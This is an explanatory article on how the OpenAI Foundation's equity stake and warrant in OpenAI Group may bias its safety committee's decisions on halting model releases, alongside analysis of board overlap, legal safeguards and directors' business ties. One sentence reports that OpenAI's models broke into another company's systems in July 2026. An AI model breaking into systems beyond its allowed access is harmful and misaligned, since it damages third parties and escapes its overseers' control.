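# Foundations funded by equity in the AI company they are meant to hold accountable

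## Why might owning shares in a company make a charity a worse overseer of it?

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. A committee of its board can order the company to hold back an AI model that the committee considers unsafe. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of the company's shares, which make up almost all of its wealth. At the end of 2025, those shares were worth about $140 billion, and the Foundation also held rights to further shares worth about $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

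Suppose the committee halts a model that OpenAI Group was counting on for the coming year's sales. Investors may then value the company less, and a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost the charity about $1.4 billion that it could have given away. When the committee votes on whether a product is safe enough to release, it therefore also affects the charity's wealth. Critics fear that this will make the committee too slow to halt a release. OpenAI presents the shares as a strength because they give the charity money to spend on its mission.

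### Charities, companies and duties

A charity in the United States exists for a public purpose and pays no tax on most of its income. In return, nobody may take its earnings as private profit. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* explains that this applies to the charity's own board members too. Large foundations commonly spread their endowments, the wealth they invest to keep making grants, over many assets, but the OpenAI Foundation has nearly everything in one company.

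A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder is entitled to a proportionate part of whatever the company pays out and usually has a vote. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. For a company on a stock exchange, trading sets that price from day to day. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, so its valuation was an estimate.

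OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people the company affects and with a stated public benefit. Ebrahim points out that the board decides how much weight to give each. On matters of safety and security, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, made this rule one of their conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

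The Foundation's directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care on someone else's behalf. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, they owe this duty to the Foundation, to its mission and to the public as its beneficiaries. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

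A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty has another interest that could lead them to act against it, whether or not they do. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict even if the verdict is fair, so courts expect the judge to step aside beforehand.

### Control rights and financial rights

In most companies, whoever owns more shares has more votes and a larger claim on the profits. OpenAI's structure separates the two. The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors through Class N stock, a special security that only the Foundation holds. Its financial claim comes from ordinary shares of the kind that other investors own. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) concludes that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Bracy and coauthor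 Orson Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake measures how much of the company it owns, and is a poor guide to what it can order the company to do. The two are easy to confuse: Ebrahim treats the stake as a sign that the Foundation has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, although the same article mentions its power to appoint every director.

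The ordinary shares have some effect on control. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes must favor the removal for it to pass. The stake therefore helps protect directors the Foundation supports, but the powers to appoint directors and to halt a release do not depend on it.

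Owning shares gives a charity a financial reason to prevent only the harms that would lower the share price. People often defend share ownership as a way to improve oversight, because an investor with money at risk has a reason to look out for waste and fraud. That works when the harm would fall on the investor, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call such costs externalities, and a share price reflects them only so far as investors expect the company to pay for them, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

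*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, links this problem to the unusual governance of AI companies. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure to maximize profit. That discretion is only as good as the judgment of the people who use it. If an overseer's own wealth biases that judgment, the bias has plenty of room to affect decisions.

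### How OpenAI came to combine the two

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. In 2019, by its own account, it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion (OpenAI, 2024). It set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped the profits that investors and employees could take, with any excess to go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 the board proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI reversed that plan in May 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control (OpenAI, 2025). Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, says the two attorneys general prompted the change. The restructuring of 28 October 2025, known as the recapitalization, gave the nonprofit its present name and its ordinary shares.

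The conflict of interest comes from the nonprofit both owning shares in the company and overseeing it. The December 2024 plan would have avoided this conflict by leaving the nonprofit with shares but no oversight role, though critics saw serious faults in the plan. The reversal restored the nonprofit's control and let it keep the shares.

The nonprofit also had a financial interest before 2025. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that put its equity at about 2 percent, on top of its right to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit would have received most of that money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Since October 2025, any change in the share price has changed the Foundation's wealth. The old caps may not have been much of a safeguard, though. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around.

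### The endowment, the directors' own money and the shared boards

Public argument about OpenAI tends to run together several conflicts that have different causes and would need different remedies.

The institutional conflict comes from the endowment. Directors don't personally profit from the endowment, but even a director with no investments faces the conflict, because caring about a charity normally includes caring about what it can afford to do. This conflict is also harder to recognize than greed. When OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), he committed the Foundation to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. A director who holds back a profitable model may be cutting the budget for medical research. That looks like a respectable reason to approve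 the model, and the director might even see approval as part of the mission.

The mission-only rule seems to forbid this reasoning, since it excludes shareholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a shareholder. But the rule only restricts what directors may consider, and the Foundation still stands to lose just as much. The California memorandum does not require the Foundation to sell shares or to limit how much of its wealth they make up.

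Directors can also have a personal conflict, through their own investments and jobs. Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold financial stakes in the for-profit subsidiary. Only directors without such stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might diverge. More recent complaints concern stakes in other companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics compiled a year after the recapitalization, lists several:

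- Chief executive Sam Altman and director Adam D'Angelo own equity in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI power.
- Taylor runs Sierra, a company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

These interests would remain even if the Foundation sold all its shares, and a board whose members had no outside investments would still have to consider the endowment.

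The third source of conflict is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, by the scorecard's count. As Foundation directors, they owe loyalty to the mission. As company directors, they must also give weight to shareholders' interests, except on safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. Ebrahim asks how people who sit on both boards could oversee themselves. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance".

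The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, and at least two directors to serve on the Foundation's board alone. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board and the committee in September 2026.

Appointing directors like Christiano reduces the overlap between the charity's board and the company's, and may well improve the committee's judgment, but the charity's endowment still depends on the company's shares. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 15 percent risk over three years of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Few directors would be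 less inclined to approve a dangerous model, and he has no vote on the company's board. Yet a costly halt would make the charity poorer whoever held his seat.

### What OpenAI and its critics say about the stake

OpenAI describes the stake as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", so that mission and commercial success "advance together". Taylor says that the better the company does, the more the shares are worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. Altman made the same point to employees in May 2025. He also argued that giving people capable AI tools is one of the most direct ways to fulfill the mission. On this view, growth serves the mission through both the products and the grants, so an overseer that gains from growth would mostly want what the mission requires.

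OpenAI relies on a rule for cases in which safety and growth conflict. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) promised that the company's charter would make the mission the guide for safety decisions. This rule works only if directors can disregard the share price when it conflicts with the mission, and OpenAI has offered no evidence that they can beyond the rule itself. Growth does pay for grants, but it does not necessarily go with caution, since a company can often grow faster by releasing a product sooner.

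Critics doubt that directors can ignore the money. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further, arguing that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this arrangement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that nonprofit leaders and watchdogs are most alarmed by the Foundation's governance.

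Much of this criticism is about shared directors and would apply even if the Foundation owned no equity. Not For Private Gain is concerned specifically about the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The group argues that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed where caution might serve the public better, and that it might bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The group infers this from the incentive and does not point to a decision that the warrant has changed.

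The same group also thinks the Foundation probably received too little. It believes the stake and the warrant together are unlikely to match the value of the earlier stake and the right to profits above the caps that the nonprofit gave up, and that any shortfall is a loss to the public. But a larger holding of OpenAI shares would strengthen the same incentive that the group worries about. Both complaints can be right if the charity could hold its wealth in another form, or if someone else oversaw the company. According to Ebrahim, a coalition of California nonprofits has asked for something close to the second option. It wants OpenAI to transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit.

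The strength of the warrant's incentive depends partly on how many shares it would bring. OpenAI had not disclosed that number when Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025, and the group asked the company to publish the terms.

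## What does the OpenAI Foundation own, and how does its wealth follow the company's value?

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the Foundation's ordinary shares, not counting its warrant, came to 26 percent of OpenAI Group. OpenAI valued them at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. In a joint statement quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*, Microsoft and OpenAI gave Microsoft's stake "on an as-converted diluted basis", which means they counted securities that can turn into shares as if they already had. The Foundation's 26 percent was presumably calculated the same way, since the three percentages add up to 100.

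The Foundation's first tax filing since then covers the year to 31 December 2025. The New York Times obtained it and reported the contents on 1 December 2026, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The $26.8 billion is very probably an estimate of the warrant's value, since OpenAI has described no other right of this kind.

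The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. The $167 billion came from exchanging an older claim on OpenAI's future profits for shares that have a price, not from a year's earnings. The $14 million evidently left out that claim. Very little of this wealth has been converted to cash so far. The Foundation gave about $41 million to some 200 organizations in 2025. Its shares can fund grants only if it sells them, borrows against them or receives dividends.

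### The stake after later funding rounds

A company that raises money usually issues new shares, which dilutes the existing owners by reducing the percentage each one holds. Dilution does not make them poorer if the new investors pay a fair price, because the company gains the cash.

After the recapitalization, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round completed by April 2026 that valued it at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Verdict put the valuation before the new money at $730 billion. The earlier owners therefore kept about 86 percent of the company (730/852), and the Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22 percent.

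The true figure could be a little lower or higher. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion" after the round, and $180 billion is 21 percent of $852 billion. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued the shares for that money, the Foundation now owns closer to 23 percent.

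In its latest funding round, which is still open, OpenAI has raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that this valuation includes the new money. A round this small hardly changes anyone's percentage. A stake of 21 to 23 percent would be worth between $260 billion and $290 billion, about twice its value at the recapitalization. This estimate ignores any shares that OpenAI has issued to employees or used to buy other companies since the spring.

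At that price, a 1 percent fall in the shares would reduce the Foundation's wealth by at least $2.6 billion, more than sixty times what it gave away in 2025. A 10 percent fall would reduce it by more than the $25 billion the Foundation has committed to spend. The Foundation would still have well over $200 billion, so it would not need to cancel any planned grants.

The Foundation also may not be able to sell its shares for anything close to $260 billion. The $11 billion bought less than 1 percent of the company, and the valuation applies the price of that small purchase to every share. OpenAI had trouble finding buyers even for that amount. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at the lower valuation, and by December it had extended the deadline. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as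 Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which one financial adviser said none of their firm's wealthy clients had shown interest. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The Foundation's wealth, which has doubled in a year, could fall as quickly.

### The delayed public offering

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, which lets the American securities regulator review a draft of the filing before the company publishes it. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI sought private funding in September, after saying it would delay its listing (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding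 round*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, the Foundation would learn sooner how much a decision had cost it. Investors now price OpenAI a few times a year, when it raises money. Many things happen between rounds, so it would be hard to tell how much of a lower price came from halting a model. On an exchange, the price would respond within minutes of the announcement of a halt, and directors, journalists and other shareholders would see an estimate of the loss the same day.

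A public offering in the United States should also make the Foundation's holdings easier to study, because the prospectus must list the company's largest owners and describe its outstanding warrants.

### How the warrant works

OpenAI has published only a short description of the warrant. Put in order, it works like this:

1. The terms fix a "set price" for OpenAI Group's shares, apparently ten times their price at the recapitalization.
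2. Nothing happens for 15 years. The warrant gives the Foundation no shares and takes nothing from other shareholders in the meantime.
3. At expiration, which should fall in October 2040, the share price either exceeds the set price or does not.
4. If it does not, the Foundation gets nothing from the warrant. If it does, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the further the price is above the set price, the more it receives.

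A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 16.6 percent a year. If the price has already roughly doubled, as the estimate above suggests, it would have to grow by about 12 percent a year from now on, which is fast for a company of this size but not unheard of.

The test is based on the price of one share. In announcing the recapitalization, Taylor called it a "valuation milestone", a less precise term, because a company's valuation also rises when it sells new shares. Since October 2025, OpenAI's valuation has grown 2.5-fold, while its share price has grown a little more than twofold. If the share price reached ten times its original level with the present number of shares, the company would be worth about $6 trillion, compared with $5 trillion if its original valuation grew tenfold.

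Whether the warrant pays out also depends on when the share price is tested. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold increase within 15 years, and its concern that the warrant favors speed draws on that reading. OpenAI says the condition depends on the price at expiration. Under that account, if the share price reached twelve times its starting level in 2032 but fell to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would earn nothing from the warrant.

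OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers or the exact set price. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company promised "significant" additional equity without defining the word. OpenAI's description also doesn't specify whether the Foundation may sell the warrant, or what would happen to it if another company bought OpenAI before 2040.

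How the Foundation's warrant works takes some guesswork. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, but also writes that the Foundation will receive more equity the higher the share price goes. An ordinary right to buy covers a fixed number of shares. The two statements are consistent if the Foundation gives up some of the shares to cover the price instead of paying cash. Suppose the warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10 each. If the share price reaches $11, the shares are worth $1,100 and cost $1,000, so the Foundation keeps the $100 difference as about 9 shares. If the share price reaches $20, the difference is $1,000, and it keeps 50 shares.

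### A worked example

On those assumptions, the warrant's value at expiration depends on N, the number of shares it covers, and P, the final share price as a multiple of the starting price. The warrant is worth N × (P − 10) if P is above 10, and nothing otherwise. The table compares the value of a warrant on one share with that of one ordinary share.

| Final share price (starting price = 1) | One ordinary share | Warrant on one share |
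|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |

If the share price rises from 11 to 20, the ordinary share gains about 80 percent and the warrant becomes ten times as valuable. Below 10, the warrant is worth nothing, whether OpenAI has done fairly well or gone bankrupt.

The terms could instead give the Foundation its extra shares free of charge once the share price passes the threshold. A warrant on one share would then be worth nothing at a price of 9.9 and 11 at a price of 11, so a small price change near the threshold would decide whether the Foundation received an enormous sum. OpenAI's statement that the amount grows with how far the price exceeds the threshold fits gradual terms better, but only the contract could confirm this.

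### Why the warrant rewards risk

Suppose OpenAI's share price starts at 1 and the company can choose between two plans. The cautious plan is certain to raise the price to exactly 10. The gamble has an even chance of raising it to 20 or cutting it to zero. An ordinary share is worth 10 on average under either plan. The warrant is worth nothing under the cautious plan and 5 on average under the gamble, because it gains value if the price reaches 20 and is worth no less at a price of zero than at 10.

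How much this matters to the Foundation depends on the size of the warrant compared with the ordinary shares, and the tax filing allows a rough guess. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, calculates the value of a right to buy one share from the current price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility (how widely the share price swings in a typical year). If the $26.8 billion is the warrant's total value, dividing it by the value per share gives the number of shares the warrant covers. The results below assume a 4 percent interest rate, no dividends and a set price of ten times the share price at the end of 2025.

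| Assumed yearly volatility | Value of a warrant on one share, as a part of the share's price | Shares covered, compared with the Foundation's ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 93% |
| 60% | 51% | 38% |
| 80% | 74% | 26% |

So the warrant might cover from a quarter of the number of shares the Foundation already owned to nearly the same number. That range is too wide to rely on heavily, and whoever appraised the warrant for the filing may have used another method. The middle column is more reliable because it does not depend on the filing. With the same share price today, doubling the volatility from 40 to 80 percent makes the warrant about three and a half times as valuable. The Foundation's warrant therefore gains value when the company's future becomes more uncertain, even if the company's prospects are no better on average.

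If the warrant covers two-fifths as many shares as the Foundation owns, close to the middle row, a gamble that is worse for other shareholders can still be better for the Foundation. Suppose the gamble has an even chance of taking the share price to eighteen times its starting level or to zero. For each ordinary share it owns, the Foundation gets 10 times the starting price under the cautious plan. Under the gamble, it gets an average of 9 times the starting price from the share and 1.6 times from the warrant, or 10.6 in all. A Foundation that looked only at its average wealth would therefore prefer the gamble, although other shareholders would be better off with the cautious plan.

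A charity need not judge a gamble only by its average outcome. If its endowment is a trillion dollars, gaining a second trillion would probably do less good than losing the first would do harm, and directors who see this would refuse the gamble. To accept it, they would also have to ignore the effects on everyone else if OpenAI takes large risks with its technology, which the mission forbids.

For small changes in the share price, the ordinary shares matter much more than the warrant. On the same assumptions, a 1 percent fall in the share price at the end of 2025 would have reduced the value of the warrant by $300 million to $500 million and the value of the shares by $1.4 billion. If the Foundation gave up the warrant, it would lose its special reason to favor risk but keep most of its financial interest in the share price.

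### What the nonprofit held before

The nonprofit's earlier right to profits above the caps was more like the warrant than like ordinary shares, because it would pay nothing until profits became enormous. Each cap was a multiple of what the investor had put in. In 2019, OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times for its first investors, so someone who had invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

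Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the nonprofit's right was worth. It never had a market price, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company did not disclose the details of the caps before the recapitalization. The amount OpenAI was prepared to give in exchange rose considerably during 2025. Reports in January put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. By September, Taylor was promising more than $100 billion.

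Mowshowitz thinks the final stake was still far too small. He argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to profit in a company worth well over $500 billion, including those rights. According to the summary of his argument in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Transformer presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer to this complaint. The warrant would give the Foundation more if the company became vastly more valuable, but no one can check whether it makes up the difference without knowing how many shares it covers.

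The disagreement is about how likely enormous profits are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps let investors and employees take $2 trillion in total, and that OpenAI has a 5 percent chance of eventually paying out $20 trillion and otherwise never reaches the caps. The nonprofit's right to the excess is then worth $900 billion on average, before discounting for the long wait. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the right is worth $90 billion, which is less than the stake the Foundation received. The exchange will therefore look like a terrible bargain for the charity to someone who expects AGI to transform the economy, but a good one to someone who expects OpenAI to become a large but ordinary technology company.

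If OpenAI were worth $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $18 trillion under the old terms. With 22 percent of the shares, it would get about $4.4 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. In every outcome below the caps, the Foundation gets much more under the new terms, because the nonprofit's reported equity before the recapitalization was only about 2 percent.

The old arrangement gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial reason than the warrant does to hope for extreme success, but much less reason than its current shares do to worry about a modest setback. If a delayed model cut OpenAI's present valuation by 5 percent, a 2 percent holding would lose a little over $1 billion. The right to excess profits would also lose some value, but it had no market price by which to measure the loss. The Foundation's current shares would lose at least $13 billion.

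## Who can stop a release at OpenAI, and whom do they answer to?

OpenAI Group's managers can hold back a model whenever they like. If they want to release it, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can block the release. The managers answer to the company's board and the committee answers to the Foundation's board, but nine people sit on both boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation and can take it to court.

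### The chain of authority

The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI in October 2025 sets out most of these powers. Paragraph 2 ties the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors to its Class N stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. Paragraph 7 makes this power hard to bypass by requiring OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells major assets, issues more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, creates other stock that votes on directors.

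The SSC can stop a model directly, which is faster than replacing directors. Under paragraph 11, it can require safety measures or halt a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they need.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, a charity, so it has no automatic authority over OpenAI Group, a separate company. Paragraph 9 therefore commits both organizations to a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

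| Who | What they can do about a release | Who can remove or challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's managers | Hold the model back | The company's board |
| OpenAI Group's board | Order the managers to hold it back | The Foundation's board; shareholders, within limits |
| SSC | Require safety measures or halt the release | The Foundation's board; the attorneys general, through the courts |
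| The Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors | The attorneys general, through the courts |
| Attorneys general | Ask a court to intervene | Voters in the two states |

The Foundation's board could also weaken its own committee. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum gives the Attorney General no veto.

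### What the public cannot read

OpenAI has not published the documents that define the SSC's powers. The Foundation's board set out those powers in a written consent of 15 September 2024, and paragraph 9 quotes only one line of it. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September update on OpenAI's compliance with the attorneys general agreements, asks OpenAI to release the consent. The group adds that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract behind the approval right, including whether that contract is still in force. A separate agreement on the staff and resources that the company must give the Foundation is also private. California's Attorney General should know more, because paragraph 9 entitles the office to a copy of the approval contract.

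Without these texts, outsiders can't tell which decisions count as safety and security decisions. The published wording covers the company's practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee oversees training and testing as well as releases. It is unclear whether the company needs the committee's approval before running a risky internal test. Not For Private Gain also raises the question of whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

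The mission-only rule also depends on what counts as safety and security, which is undefined. If OpenAI defines the terms narrowly, its directors may weigh shareholders' interests in more decisions. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

### Does the mission-only rule remove the conflict?

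The mission-only rule described in paragraph 8 is the main legal protection against financial bias. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On the plainest reading, a director may not count losses to either the Foundation or Microsoft as a reason against halting a model.

A director could answer that the endowment serves the mission by paying for grants, including some for making AI safer. On that view, a large loss to the Foundation would set back the mission, so the director could consider that loss and still claim to be considering only the mission.

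The plain reading of the rule seems stronger. If a shareholder's financial interest became a mission interest whenever the shareholder promised to spend the money well, the rule would restrain concern for the financial interests of every shareholder except the one whose committee makes the decision. But the terms published by the two attorneys general do not address this point. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings says she aimed to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the mission and to get the charity a fair financial deal. She does not discuss what happens when a safety decision affects the charity's own wealth.

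It is also unclear how the rule applies to SSC members. A company's charter governs that company's directors, and neither the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, nor its newest member, Paul Christiano, is one. Paragraph 8 mentions SSC members' decisions, but in a sentence about what the company's board must consider. Under paragraph 5, Kolter and Christiano owe their duties as directors partly to the Foundation, and the duties of loyalty and care toward a charity ordinarily include looking after its assets. The attorneys general probably meant the mission-only rule to prevail on safety matters, and a court would probably read it that way, but the text could have been much clearer.

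A director who follows the rule exactly can still find non-financial reasons to release a model. A delay might let a less careful rival take the lead, or keep a useful tool from people who need it. These arguments concern the mission, so the rule permits them, and sometimes they will be right. But a director who knows what a halt would cost the Foundation may give them too much weight without noticing. The rule can do little to prevent this because it only limits which reasons directors may act on.

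### Who could detect a breach?

A director who broke the mission-only rule would probably not say so. Other committee members might notice if the director talked about the share price, but a vote to release a model would not reveal the motive behind it. The memorandum does not require the SSC to write down its reasons. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general in 2025 to insist on records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

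The California Attorney General has regular access to OpenAI. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff at least quarterly. The paragraph does not mention the SSC. Paragraph 17 requires an annual public report on the company's progress toward its mission, but the report does not have to list the SSC's decisions.

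Under paragraph 20, the Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions for which the Foundation must give 21 days' notice. Paragraph 19 lists these transactions: a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The release of a dangerous model is not on the list, so the Attorney General would have to pay for any experts needed to assess one.

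The attorneys general have considerable power once they suspect a breach. Under paragraph 24, disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The two offices can also enforce the duties that directors owe to a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they would have to show that the reasons were commercial, and the release could easily happen before a lawsuit ended.

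California also has reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. The memorandum's opening pages mention the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and paragraph 1 commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. If strict enforcement slowed the company's growth, the state would gain fewer jobs and less tax revenue, though this does not show that the Attorney General would be lenient.

Members of Congress have had trouble getting information about safety failures. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and complained that OpenAI's report "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rep. Casar told OpenAI in a letter published by his office that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he requested. Hawley and Casar wanted records of what the models had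 done, but a breach of the mission-only rule would leave much less evidence, because whether directors broke the rule depends on what they were thinking.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is weaker than it looks, because the two boards have nearly the same members. If the Foundation's eleven directors voted on replacing the company's board for ignoring a danger, nine of them would be voting on their own seats. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of those nine votes to win. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal primarily to the company. It argued that the Class N stock would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report from February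 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defense against a takeover by Elon Musk.

The agreements are meant to keep part of the SSC separate. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may observe all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any other safety and security information it gives them. He cannot vote at those meetings, and he depends on the company's managers to recognize a problem and report it to the board.

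The agreements gave the Foundation until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on its own board. Christiano's appointment in September met Delaware's version of this condition. Paragraph 14 of California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the Foundation) to serve only on that board. Taken literally, "current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not, but it more likely means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, like Kolter, may observe the company's board.

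Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI there, and out of all model evaluations. Any SSC member other than Kolter and Christiano is also a director of the company and has to switch between two sets of duties. Under paragraph 21, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train these directors each year.

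### Directors' outside interests

In July 2026 OpenAI added two chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count in September, six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez, Vince, Altman and Taylor, they were:

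- Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

These ties create different incentives. An investor in data centers gains when AI companies grow quickly. A bank that uses OpenAI's models benefits from good products at low prices, but a model that mishandled its customers' accounts could seriously damage it. Vélez and Vince might even be more cautious than directors without such ties, but it would be awkward for them to halt a model that their own companies were waiting to use.

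Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a director meets the second condition. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily satisfies the first. Not For Private Gain nevertheless rates the company as potentially noncompliant because so many of the other directors have business ties.

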